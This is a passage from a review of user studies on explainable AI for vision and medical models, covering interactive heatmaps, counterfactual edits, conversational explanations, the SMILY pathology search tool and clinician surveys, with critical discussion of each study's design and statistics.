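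Real scores also worked better than random numbers, so the benefit did not come just from participants becoming more cautious when they saw a number. When He and colleagues relabelled the same scores as general "AI confidence", the results hardly changed. Participants seem to have used the size of the number without needing to know what it measured.

Participants had nothing to select or change, so this gain came from extra information. GPT-4o had checked the explanation against the image, which participants couldn't see. The scores would probably help less if people could see the image. Unlike the explanations in the loan experiment, these scores reduced overreliance, perhaps because they partly indicated whether the answer was right.

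The accuracy figures leave out "unsure" answers, so a score that led people to answer "unsure" on harder questions could raise the figures without improving people's judgment. He et al. also call for extensive testing with blind and low-vision people.

He and colleagues also tried replacing the numbers with short descriptions, such as a list of the visual claims that GPT-4o could and couldn't confirm. For Visual Fidelity, this worked slightly better than the number. For Contrastiveness, describing the other answers that the explanation might support reduced accuracy, so more detail is not always better, even when it explains a useful score.

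### Guessing whether a model will be right

Researchers had tested explanations of visual question answering for years before these scores. In *Multimodal Explanations*, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) trained a model to write a sentence justifying its answer and highlight the relevant part of the image. For example, when the model was asked whether a meal was healthy, it answered no, mentioned a hot dog and highlighted it.

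Participants saw the image, the question, the correct answer and the explanation, but not the model's answer. They had to guess whether the model was right, and it was right in half the cases. A second test used photos of people doing various activities.

| Explanation | Questions about photos | Activities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.5% |
| Text only | 61.5% | 76.5% |
| Text and highlighted region | 70.0% | 80.5% |

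The display was static, so these gains also came from extra information. Some of the improvement in the last row may be due to better text, because the model's sentences improved when it learned to highlight regions.

The explanations could also reveal the model's hidden answer. When the model mislabelled an activity as vacuuming, its explanation was consistent with vacuuming. Anyone who knows the correct activity can infer from that explanation that the model was wrong, without learning when it tends to make mistakes.

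In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020) assigned 90 participants to six groups of 15. Participants looked at an image and a question and predicted whether the model would answer correctly, before seeing its answer. One group had no explanations. Another saw a heatmap of the model's attention, and a third could also edit the heatmap, which changed part of the model's calculation. The other groups saw highlighted objects, descriptions and diagrams of the scene, or all the explanations together.

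The editable version worked in four steps:

1. The user looked at the attention map and predicted whether the model would be right.
2. The model's answer appeared together with the correct one.
3. The user drew a new attention map, trying to correct a wrong answer or change a right one.
4. The model multiplied its image activations by the new map, which strengthened the marked areas and weakened the others, and answered again.

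Explanations improved predictions overall, but the improvement was significant only for questions the model got wrong. People who could edit the attention map were more confident than those in the other explanation groups, but their predictions were less accurate on average. They did no better than the group with a fixed attention map, which is the most relevant comparison because both groups saw the same kind of explanation.

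Alipour and colleagues interpret the higher confidence as a sign that people had built a better mental model of the system, but higher confidence without higher accuracy could equally be overconfidence. They suggest that people might learn more from several rounds of editing than from one.

Editing also took time, which left participants with editable maps less practice at predicting the model. Participants answered as many questions as they could in an hour, and those with editable maps averaged about 68, compared with about 122 for those with fixed maps. They edited the map only after making their main prediction on each question, so editing could help only if it taught them something that applied to later questions. An experiment that gave both groups the same number of questions would show whether the lost practice matters.

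The participants' ratings were also a poor guide to which explanations to trust. People who rated an explanation as more helpful tended to predict more accurately when the model was right, but less accurately when it was wrong. Seeing every type of explanation didn't help either. In interviews, some participants said there was too much information, and some were confused when explanations conflicted.

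### Learning from edited photos

In *Improving Users' Mental Model with Attention-directed Counterfactual Edits*, Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2021) used a prediction task to test whether edited photos teach people how a model behaves. They showed online workers a photo, a question and the model's answer. Some workers also saw the model's answers to two edited versions of the photo, each with a different area removed and filled in. All the workers then saw a third edited version and predicted whether the model's answer would change.

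The edited examples raised accuracy from 61.30% to 66.98%. These figures are averages over two types of case, so someone who always gives the same prediction scores 50%. The comparison group saw no examples, so the gain could come from the edits or just from seeing more of the model's answers.

A second experiment did include that control. Workers predicted whether the model would answer the same question correctly for a new, unedited photo. The table shows how often they were right, depending on which two examples they had seen.

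| Examples | Model right | Model wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.42% | 45.60% | 58.01% |
| Random photos and questions | 78.26% | 46.30% | 62.28% |
| Edits in areas chosen from human attention | 73.14% | 54.48% | 63.81% |
| Edits in areas chosen from the model's attention | 77.16% | 42.81% | 59.98% |
| Real photos with a different answer | 85.88% | 43.84% | 64.86% |

Most of the improvement came from seeing more examples. Two random examples raised the average by 4.3 percentage points. Edits chosen from human attention added another 1.5 points, and real photos with a different answer added 2.6. Alipour and colleagues conclude that these examples are better than random ones but don't report a significance test for the differences.

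Although the averages don't show it, people who saw edits based on human attention were best at predicting the model's mistakes, at 54%, compared with 46% for those who saw random examples. They were worse at predicting its correct answers, so they may only have become more sceptical. The edits could still be useful to a developer looking for faults.

In these experiments, the researchers chose every edit. The human attention maps recorded where other people had looked to answer the same questions, and edits based on them worked better than edits based on the model's own attention. This is some evidence that users could choose informative edits themselves with a tool like the 2018 inpainting browser. To test this directly, researchers could let one group choose its own edits and show a second group the same edits and answers. Both groups would have the same information, so any difference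 in their predictions would come from choosing the edits.

### Showing more steps of the calculation

*MultiViz* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) combines four explanations of the same prediction in one interface. The first shows which words and image regions mattered, and the second shows how words and regions affected each other. The third shows features from the model's last layers, with the parts of the input that activate them and other examples that activate them strongly. The fourth shows how much each feature contributed to the answer.

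The second stage needs a way to separate the joint effect of a word and an image region from their individual effects. If x₁ represents the word and x₂ the region, we can write the model's output as

f(x₁, x₂) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + g₁₂(x₁, x₂)

where g₁₂ is the joint effect. MultiViz calculates ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂, which measures how much the effect of changing the word depends on the region. The first two terms disappear because each depends on only one input. For example, if the output is 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 4x₁x₂, the result is 4, and without the last term it would be 0. When the user selects the word "birds", the system highlights the regions with the largest values, which in one photo were the birds.

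To test the stages, Liang and colleagues asked people to predict how a model called LXMERT would answer 20 questions about images. Three people used each version of the interface.

| What people saw | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Important words and regions | 55.0% |
| The above and their joint effects | 65.0% |
| The above and what activated the main features | 61.7% |
| The above and other examples that activated those features | 71.7% |
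| The above and each feature's weight in the answer | 81.7% |

Users could click through the displays, but each row after the first also added information, so the experiment can't separate the effect of interaction from that of the added explanations. It shows that the full set of explanations helped people predict the answers, but a fixed printout of all the stages might have worked just as well. With only three people per version, individual differences may also explain some of the changes between versions. A larger test of the full interface, with 100 questions, gave a similar result of 80%, which makes it less likely that the 20 questions were unusually easy.

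Liang and colleagues also asked people to classify the model's mistakes by where they arose: in processing the words or image separately, in relating the two, or in the final prediction. Five people used MultiViz and five had no displays. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, agreement for LXMERT was 0.60 among people who used MultiViz and 0.14 among those without displays. But the study had no independent record of where each mistake arose, and a misleading display could lead everyone to the same wrong answer.

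In one debugging case, three people used MultiViz to examine the five features that were most active when LXMERT made mistakes. Two of these features were consistently related to questions about colour. The model did especially badly with blue, and was right in only 5.5% of cases where either its answer or the correct answer was blue. Liang and colleagues then searched the program's code and found that it swapped the red and blue colour channels.

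Users' interpretation of the features led to a fault that the researchers could confirm in the code. However, the researchers did not compare this approach with simpler methods. A table of mistakes grouped by correct answer would also have shown that the model struggled with blue, and might have led them to the same code.

### Learning about a model through conversation

Three trials from 2026 measured how well people performed with conversational explanations. All three used tables of data rather than images, so they are only indirect evidence about vision tools.

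*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) compared a chat assistant with fixed text. Forty-two people predicted bike rentals from details such as the weather and time of day, with help from a model. The researchers had deliberately trained the model on too little data, so it made obvious mistakes, such as predicting more rentals in strong winds. Everyone saw the same charts of how each detail affected the model's prediction. One group could also ask a language model questions, while the other had a list of prepared questions and answers.

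Participants first practised on 16 cases with feedback. They then made predictions and answered questions about the model without the chat or the prepared answers, so the test measured what they had learned rather than what they could look up. Advocates of agentic interpretability recommend this kind of test.

| Measure | Chat | Prepared answers |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the model's behaviour (chance: 20%) | 50% | 47% |
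| Questions about where the model was most wrong (chance: 17%) | 34% | 31% |
| Average error in predicted rentals | 100.7 | 97.9 |

None of the differences was significant. Both groups predicted rentals better than the model, whose average error was 120.6, but everyone had charts, feedback and some form of help. The improvement may also have come partly from common sense about when people cycle.

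The data are compatible with a sizeable effect of the chat, though Kruschel and colleagues doubt that a much larger sample would change the result substantially. By a rough calculation from their significance test, the chat could have reduced the average error by about 10 rentals or increased it by about 15. Both are large compared with the 21 rentals by which participants beat the model. Participants also made only modest use of the assistance, so the trial is a weak test of what a long conversation could teach.

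The quality of the chat can make a large difference. *SIMXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had 30 people without specialist knowledge use two chat systems to answer questions about a model trained on diabetes data. Both systems had the same model and explanations. The older one, TalkToModel, interprets questions with a fixed grammar and can fail to identify what "it" refers to in a follow-up. SimXAI uses a language model to interpret each question in the context of the conversation and request the right explanation.

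Participants answered 92.1% of the questions correctly with SimXAI and 59.0% with TalkToModel. With SimXAI, they also needed about half as many messages per correct answer. The gain came from better interaction, because the same information was available in both systems. But people could use the chat while answering, so the result measures how easily they found information, not how well they could predict the model afterwards. Neither group had a static explanation, so the trial also doesn't show that SimXAI is better than a well-organised page.

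*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) compared a chat assistant with a clinical dashboard. Both explained the same model, which predicted heart disease from patients' records, and both let users change a patient's details to see whether the prediction changed. Ten people with healthcare backgrounds took part, but the researchers excluded five for suspected misuse of AI or other improper answers. The remaining five used both interfaces.

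With either interface, everyone correctly reported a patient's prediction and the effect of changing one detail. The clearest difference was on a question about which detail had contributed most to one patient's prediction. Four of the five answered correctly with the chat, but with the dashboard all five named the detail that mattered most across all patients. The dashboard showed both rankings side by side, and two participants said they weren't sure which one to use.

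This suggests that conversation has a specific advantage, since an answer about one patient can leave out the general ranking. A clearer label on the dashboard might have the same benefit. The two interfaces also used different patients for this question, which might partly explain the difference. The chat caused a different misunderstanding for one person, who was asked what kind of model made the predictions and named Gemini, the language model that ran the chat, instead of the much simpler classifier.

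The participants generally found the chat easier to use and felt they understood it better, but their typical ratings of trust and future use were the same for both. Five people are too few to draw conclusions about healthcare workers in general, so Barbu and colleagues report only descriptive results.

The confusion over the two rankings shows people reading into an explanation an answer that it doesn't contain. The interview study in *Explanation Navigator* (2026) tests for this by asking participants which of four questions a particular explanation can answer. It then checks whether their mistakes disappear when they are given first a dashboard and later a chat with additional explanations. The same test would also be suitable for heatmaps.

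*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026) covers several explanation formats for chest X-rays, including a chatbot alone, a chatbot with a heatmap and a chatbot with a box drawn around part of the image. Comparing a heatmap alone with a heatmap and chatbot would again fail to isolate the effect of interaction, because the chatbot also adds information by describing the scan.

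## Observed use, interviews and surveys

In the blackjack experiment, 29 of the 52 players who had sliders never used them, and their scores don't show why. Researchers can find out more by watching people use a tool and asking what they are thinking. Studies of this kind are usually small, and few measure whether people make better decisions, but they can reveal uses and misunderstandings that the designers didn't expect.

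### Twelve ways to explain a bird

Panigrahi and colleagues watched 24 people try explanations of a bird classifier. Six participants knew about both machine learning and birds, six knew about neither, and twelve knew about only one. Everyone saw a heatmap, a list of concepts and a set of prototypes, each in four versions: static, with a slider for filtering, with overlays that appeared when the user pointed at a bird part or concept, and with six menus for editing the bird.

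Participants had about two minutes with each of the 12 explanations. They then named the parts of the bird that the explanation showed as most and least important.

The explanations were mock-ups, which let the researchers control what people saw. *How Do You Take Your Ice Cream?* (Panigrahi, 2025), a longer account of the study, gives an example in which changing the bird's back from solid to striped moved the heatmap slightly but didn't change the prediction. Since no live model produced these responses, the study is about how people read and use the displays, and can't show whether they learned anything true about a classifier.

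Participants preferred overlays to both the static and the editing versions. They also found it significantly easier to connect the explanation with parts of the photo when using overlays than when using any other version. One person said that overlays contained more information but that "it doesn't feel like more information".

Ratings for understanding did not differ significantly between the versions. This result is hard to interpret because the questionnaire printed in the paper has no statement about understanding the model. The closest statement is about whether the explanation was difficult to read. Panigrahi and colleagues also don't report how often people named the right bird parts with each version, so the study can't show whether the popular overlays led to more accurate readings.

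### Too many edits

Twelve of the 24 participants found image editing overwhelming. Six menus with two options each gave 64 possible birds, and a single edit could change the photo, the prediction and several parts of the explanation at once. Eleven people had trouble working out which edit had caused which change. In 61 of the 72 trials with editing, participants dealt with this by changing one feature at a time and restoring it before trying the next.

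Editing still helped some people correct a misreading. The static list of concepts, which crossed out any concept absent from the photo, confused sixteen participants. Six of them cleared up their confusion by editing the bird and watching the list change. One said that changing a part's colour had shown what the crossing-out meant. These six learned how to read the list, which a short caption might also have taught them.

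Twenty participants said editing was useful for understanding how the model reasoned in general, and some wanted to try it on other birds. Evidently, people can feel they are learning about a model even when the display is a mock-up.

Panigrahi and colleagues recommend that tools allow only one edit at a time, limit the number of possible edits and resulting changes, and start with a static view that is useful on its own, so that people can ignore the controls.

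The first recommendation has a drawback, because single edits can't show when two parts carry the same information, as the cat's face and body do in the Shapley example. A tool could start with single edits and let people combine them once they understand the results. Limiting the options also means the designer decides which questions users can ask.

The comparison between versions was not entirely fair. For example, the filtered heatmap replaced the colour scale with a plain mask, so people may have been reacting to the missing colours as well as to the slider. Two minutes was too short for some participants, and all participants had academic or research affiliations. Panigrahi and colleagues warn that with more time, users might keep editing until the explanation seemed to confirm what they already believed.

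### What pathologists wanted from image search

SMILY (Similar Medical Images Like Yours) gives doctors more specific controls. A pathologist gives it an image of tissue, and it shows similar images from past patients with their diagnoses. It doesn't make a diagnosis itself. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) describes the tool's design and two evaluations with pathologists. Lu and Perer published their neuron-naming tool for mammograms without an evaluation of this kind.

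Three pathologists met the designers for an hour about every other week over several months. They began with paper cut-outs of search results and later tried working prototypes. Much of the discussion was about prostate cancer, which pathologists grade by likely severity on the Gleason scale. Neighbouring grades can look alike, but the choice between them can determine whether a patient has chemotherapy or surgery, or is only monitored.

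The pathologists usually had a diagnosis in mind and wanted to check it against the alternatives. One described needing a safety net of "what else could this look like?" The most similar images may all have the same diagnosis, so SMILY lets users group the results by diagnosis and choose which diagnoses to compare.

They also wanted to specify what kind of similarity mattered in a search. Sometimes this was a single gland, and sometimes a pattern running through the whole image, which they described with words such as "rosette" or "silky". Their priorities could change within one case, and inflammation might be important at one point but a distraction a few minutes later.

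### Searching by region, example and concept

SMILY uses a general-purpose neural network to turn each image into an embedding of 128 numbers. It compares the query's embedding with the stored ones and displays about 15 of the closest images per page. Three controls let the pathologist change the query without changing the network.

The first control is cropping. The pathologist draws a box around part of the image, such as a gland, and SMILY searches with that part alone, comparing it only with image crops of a similar size. The network can't process very long or narrow shapes, so if the pathologist draws one, a red outline shows the area SMILY will use.

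The second control lets the pathologist mark useful search results and ask for more like them. If the marked images have the embeddings e₁ to eₙ, the new query is their average:

q′ = (1/n) Σ eᵢ

SMILY ignores the original image at this point, because the pathologists found the results easier to interpret when they depended only on the chosen examples. Any irrelevant feature the examples share stays in the average. One pathologist noticed that the results weren't improving because the chosen examples all contained a lot of stroma, the connective tissue around the glands.

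The third control is a set of sliders for concepts such as "fused glands". Each slider shifts the query in a direction that SMILY has learned from labelled images:

1. Two pathologists mark which of 100 images contain fused glands.
2. A linear classifier learns to separate the embeddings of images with fused glands from those of images without them. It gives each embedding e the score w · e + b, which is positive on one side of a boundary and negative on the other.
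3. The list of numbers w points at right angles to the boundary, which is the direction in which the score rises fastest. Dividing w by its length ‖w‖ gives a direction V of length 1.
4. When the pathologist moves the slider to s, SMILY calculates the new query q′ = q + sV and finds the images closest to it.

The classifier's score for the new query is

w · q′ + b = (w · q + b) + s‖w‖

so a positive s raises the score for fused glands and a negative s lowers it. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with q = (0.2, 0.1), w = V = (0.6, 0.8) and b = 0. The original score is 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20. Setting the slider to 0.5 gives q′ = (0.5, 0.5) and a score of 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.70.

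The direction depends on which images the classifier has to separate. Sliding away from "fused glands" sometimes gave images with no glands at all, although the pathologists expected separate glands. Cai and colleagues solved this by training the classifier on images of the two opposite concepts. Adding a concept takes little work, because a direction learned from 20 labelled images was very similar to one learned from all the labelled images (cosine similarity of about 0.9).

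The sliders move a search query without changing the network's activations, so they only resemble steering. The pathologist sees past cases that lie in the direction the query moved, along with their diagnoses.

### Do the controls work as labelled?

In the first evaluation, pathologists rated from 1 to 7 how strongly the desired feature was present in search results. They compared results with and without each control, and didn't know which were which.

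| Control | Query images | Rating without it | Rating with it | Feature more present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped region | 10 | 2.8 | 5.3 | 88% of cases |
| Averaged examples | 40 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 82% of cases |
| Concept slider | 40 | 2.6 | 5.4 | 99% of cases |

Averaging examples made the feature less present in 7% of cases, either because the first results contained no good examples or because the chosen examples showed several features at once.

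Another pathologist tried to guess the concepts' names from the slider results, and most guesses were right. For fused glands, though, the pathologist also named three other concepts, two of which tend to occur with fused glands. At the slider's maximum, some unwanted results showed harmless stroma, whose small dots look a little like extremely fused glands.

These tests are good evidence that the controls change the results roughly as labeled. They don't show that the images SMILY ranks as similar come from patients with the same disease.

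### Unanimous preference, unclear accuracy

For the second evaluation, Cai and colleagues recruited 12 pathologists who averaged almost ten years of experience after training. Each examined six prostate images on which earlier pathologists had disagreed. They used SMILY for three images and a conventional search page, which displayed the most similar images in a grid, for the other three. The table shows their average ratings on scales from 1 to 7.

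| Rating | Conventional search | SMILY |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the images for diagnosis | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| Effort required | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Help in thinking through the diagnosis | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Capability of the system | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| Benevolence of the system | 2.6 | 5.8 |
| Willingness to use it in practice | 2.7 | 5.6 |

All these differences were statistically significant, and all 12 pathologists preferred SMILY. If each had been equally likely to prefer either interface, the chance of all 12 choosing SMILY would be 1 in 4,096, so even a small study can establish a preference this strong. However, the pathologists could probably tell which interface was new and may have wanted to encourage its designers.

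Accuracy and confidence did not differ significantly between the interfaces. With 36 cases per interface, the study was too small to rule out a loss in accuracy, although Cai and colleagues describe a preference for SMILY "without a loss in diagnostic accuracy". If the pathologists were right about 70% of the time, for example, a rough 95% interval for the difference would extend 21 percentage points in either direction. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that detecting subtle differences would require a full clinical trial.

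The higher trust is therefore hard to evaluate. The biggest gap was in benevolence, meaning whether a system seems to act in the user's interest. A search that responds to requests may well give that impression even if it doesn't improve diagnoses.

In the activity logs, pathologists clicked through an average of 2.6 further pages of results with the conventional page and 0.4 with SMILY. They spent a median of 15 seconds per round on the sliders and 86 on the examples, which took time to choose. Choosing examples sometimes changed the results so subtly that people weren't sure whether the search had improved.

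### Testing the algorithm and themselves

Cai and colleagues designed the controls to improve searches, but the pathologists also used them to investigate the algorithm. When a result surprised them, they formed theories about what had caused it, such as a few isolated nuclei or a large benign gland at the edge of the image. One suspected a second gland was responsible and wanted to cut it out and search again.

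A surprising result could also mean that the pathologist had missed something. One got many images of PIN, a condition in which prostate cells look abnormal but have not become cancer, and said "Now I'm questioning myself". To find out which explanation was right, pathologists removed the feature they thought was misleading the search and searched again. If the PIN images disappeared, the search had probably returned them because of that feature.

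This test is sensible but has two weaknesses. SMILY compares a crop only with stored crops of similar size, so cropping also changes which images it searches. The PIN images might therefore disappear for a reason unrelated to the removed feature. A second crop of the same size that includes the feature would help control for this. Also, even if the feature does cause SMILY to return images of PIN, the test doesn't show whether the feature is a real sign of PIN.

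*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) describes similar behaviour among kidney specialists and obstetricians, who came to trust a system partly by trying to prove it wrong ("adversarial verification"). Testing a system this way gives people a better reason to trust it than liking its controls does.

Other pathologists used SMILY in a way that could mislead them. They felt reassured when each round of searching produced more images with the diagnosis they had in mind. But marking several images of grade 3 cancer as good examples moves the new query closer to grade 3 images, so more of them will probably appear whatever the patient has. One pathologist, while using a slider, worried about "injecting too much of my interpretation into it".

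Participants using CHM-Corr++ had a related problem when repeated selections left a wrong label unchanged. Cai and colleagues found no evidence that SMILY made decisions worse, but they suggest two safeguards. The tool could point out searches the user hasn't tried, and it could highlight a diagnosis outside the user's current focus when new results support it.

### Developers looking for planted faults

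Developers have a different use for explanations, because they can change the model. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) observed 18 machine learning practitioners looking for faults in a classifier for ten bird species. Each had an hour to decide whether the model, supposedly left behind by an intern, was ready for release.

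The researchers had created the faults by carefully choosing the training photos. For instance, every photo of a Gila woodpecker included a cactus, so the model learned to identify the bird by the cactus. It also learned to recognise pine grosbeaks by their red colour, although the females are yellow. Some faults caused visible mistakes, while others were hidden because the model reached the right answer for a bad reason, such as identifying hooded mergansers by the water around them.

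The interface showed how often the model confused each pair of species. Clicking on a pair opened the relevant photos with heatmaps. Crowd workers had named what the heatmaps highlighted, and the tool turned these names into statistics. If "cactus" was highlighted in 20 of 100 photos and the model classified 5 of those 20 correctly, the charts showed a frequency of 20% and an accuracy of 25%. Users could also search for photos by feature, for example to find every misclassified photo with a highlighted cactus.

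Participants found an average of 3.5 faults with suitable remedies, counting a fault without a remedy as half, and the most successful found seven. Several participants noticed that the model mistook yellow female pine grosbeaks for American goldfinches, and proposed treating male and female grosbeaks as separate classes.

Participants had help finding some of these faults. After they had explored the tool freely, the researchers asked them about four particular failures. Participants rarely thought to look for hidden faults until prompted. The published charts also leave out three experienced participants who found fewer than two faults, so the average may make the tool look somewhat better than it was.

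Balayn and colleagues planted known faults, which would have been useful in the ExCritique experiment, but they had no comparison group, so we can't tell how many faults the same people would have found with only the photos and a table of mistakes.

All 18 participants browsed the explanations on display, but only half used the search function. Those who did mostly used it to check a suspicion, for example that a feature appeared only in photos with a particular mistake. Three said searching was especially efficient for people who already know which features tend to cause problems. One of them, who worked with medical images, wanted to search X-rays directly for background features such as part of a pacemaker.

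A search in this tool can show that photos with a highlighted cactus are often misclassified. It doesn't rerun the model, so it can't show what the model would have predicted without the cactus. That would require editing the photos, as in the 2018 inpainting browser.

### What developers didn't question

Some participants wrongly assumed that whatever the heatmap highlighted in a correctly classified photo must be a good feature, and that the features in misclassified photos must be bad. The model classified the hooded mergansers correctly, for example, but did so by relying on water. Other participants formed a theory from a few photos and didn't check others. One decided early that the model relied too heavily on colour for most species, then looked at other species mainly to confirm this and missed more specific faults.

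Few participants questioned whether the displays accurately represented the model. Only two asked how the tool calculated the heatmaps, and none considered that the highlighted pixels might be partly noise. Four doubted the statistics, which depend on crowd workers' names for the highlighted areas. A worker might write "red wing" when the model had responded to the wing's shape. If machine learning practitioners rarely raise these doubts, users with less technical training probably won't either.

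Experience affected how people used the tool, but not always as expected. Some beginners found one fault or none because they didn't know where to start. Hearing how other participants had used the explanations was enough to help people who were stuck. Experts were often reluctant to try unfamiliar explanations and relied on heatmaps, which they already knew. Balayn and colleagues had left out guidance to see how people worked on their own, but they recommend including it in a real tool, along with warnings about common misreadings.

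### What doctors say about explanations

*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, by Julia Wagner and Tim Schlippe, reports a survey in which 33 participants rated explanations of chest X-ray diagnoses. Most were physicians, but 15% were medical students, and only 12% specialised in radiology. The table shows average ratings from 1 to 5 for statements about the explanations, for example that they were complete or would speed up diagnosis.

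| Explanation | Understandable | Complete | Fast | Usable in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.24 | 1.85 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Heatmap | 2.73 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.42 |
| Box around the relevant area | 3.67 | 2.91 | 3.36 | 3.55 |
| Written report | 3.70 | 3.24 | 3.06 | 3.36 |
| Chatbot | 3.67 | 2.76 | 2.73 | 2.76 |
| Box and written report | 4.18 | 3.91 | 3.82 | 3.88 |

The box and report together were clearly the most popular. Doctors already know both forms, since their colleagues mark X-rays and write reports. The heatmap scored lower than having no explanation on every measure except completeness.

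The chatbot did no better than the report, but this is weak evidence against conversational explanation. The questionnaire seems to have shown doctors a finished exchange rather than letting them ask their own questions, so they could judge whether the text was too long but not whether a follow-up question would have helped.

The doctors also gave their own diagnoses after seeing one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis with each kind of explanation. According to the paper's summary, 50% of them trusted false diagnoses, but the results section could equally mean that they accepted the false diagnosis in half of all cases. In that case, if each doctor saw several false diagnoses, far more than half of the doctors might have accepted at least one.

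Even with the popular box and report, 32% of the doctors' diagnoses were wrong and another 20% were partly wrong. Wrong diagnoses were most common with heatmaps. Wagner and Schlippe don't report how often the same doctors would have been wrong without AI, so these figures don't show how many errors the AI's false diagnoses caused. Few of the doctors were radiologists, so some of the X-rays may have been difficult for them.

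Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, asked 26 radiologists and 20 trainees what they wanted from such models, without having them try a tool. The respondents came from hospitals connected to one university, and 42 of the 46 said they needed explainability to trust a model.

Their other answers were less absolute. Most said that an unexplained model could still become part of their work if it consistently performed about as well as radiologists. Asked how they would judge a model, they ranked its performance first, its confidence second and its explanations third. They may be willing to use a reliable model without fully trusting it, or "necessary" may have been an easy word to agree with in a questionnaire.

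Counterfactual explanations were the least popular option, chosen by 33%. Radiologists might still like an editing tool. About half of the respondents had no significant experience with machine learning, and someone who has never used a counterfactual may find it hard to imagine what it is for. Many respondents wanted a way to give feedback and adjust a model's predictions, which is also a form of interaction.

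Such expectations can be unreliable, as responses to heatmaps show. In the radiologists' survey, 65% of trainees and 79% of senior radiologists said heatmaps would help make a model explainable. The physicians who saw actual heatmaps gave them some of the lowest ratings in their survey. The two groups had different jobs and answered different questions, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they are a good reason to show people an example before asking what they want.

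Senior radiologists were also sceptical of one of the main arguments for explanations, that they help reveal bias. Most (86%) worried about bias in a model's training or data, but only half thought an explainable model would be better at revealing it, and the rest were unsure. Their caution seems reasonable, given how many developers overlooked the planted faults that caused no visible errors.

### When opinions and performance disagree

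Small studies are good at finding problems but poor at measuring how common they are. If a display confuses one user in five, a study of 12 people has a 93% chance of including at least one who is confused (1 − 0.8¹²). But when 12 of 24 people find editing overwhelming, a 95% interval for the true proportion runs from about 30% to 70%. The interval also assumes the 24 are typical of the people who will use the tool.

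Volunteers are often not typical of the doctors who might use these systems. In the chest X-ray survey, 91% of participants said they were open to new technologies, and 43 of the 46 people in the radiology survey were interested in using machine learning at work. Doctors who dislike AI may be less likely to answer questions about it. Volunteers also know they are being observed, so they may try controls they would ignore on a busy day.

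People can't always report how an explanation affects them, and asking more people wouldn't solve this problem. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a study by Gaube and colleagues in which clinicians said they were sceptical of AI advice but relied on it anyway. It also describes an experiment by Prinster and colleagues in which the type of explanation changed radiologists' accuracy and how willing they were to follow the AI, largely without their noticing. A questionnaire would probably have missed both effects.

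A study quoted in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) found that when the AI was wrong, people performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. This may be because an explanation that makes a decision feel easy also makes an error easier to accept. A developer who chose the most popular version would then leave people most exposed to the AI's mistakes.

Showing experts a model's uncertainty may not prevent this either. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells while seeing a model's prediction and an uncertainty score. They agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Adding explanations of the uncertainty made them more confident in correct predictions and less confident in wrong predictions with high uncertainty. The paper does not report the same improvement for wrong predictions with low uncertainty,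 which are the most dangerous because users see no warning.

Research on explainable AI in healthcare still relies heavily on users' opinions. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 user studies, 27 of which involved images. Understanding was measured most often, in 33 studies, but researchers mostly just asked people whether they understood. Only two studies used questionnaires that tested people's picture of how the model worked. Twenty-three studies measured task performance. Only one checked whether an explanation matched the model's actual reasoning, partly because the review excluded purely automatic tests.

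Eighteen of the 82 systems had interactive elements, a category that included simple filters and pop-up labels. Only two of those 18 studies examined users' sense of control, one of the main benefits designers claim for interaction.

The studies had an average of 34.5 participants, but many were small. Of the 41 studies that used only quantitative methods, 21 had 16 participants or fewer, and only six of those reported this as a limitation. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues recognise that doctors are hard to recruit, and recommend detailed interviews and observation when only a few are available, because average ratings from so few people are weak evidence about anyone else.
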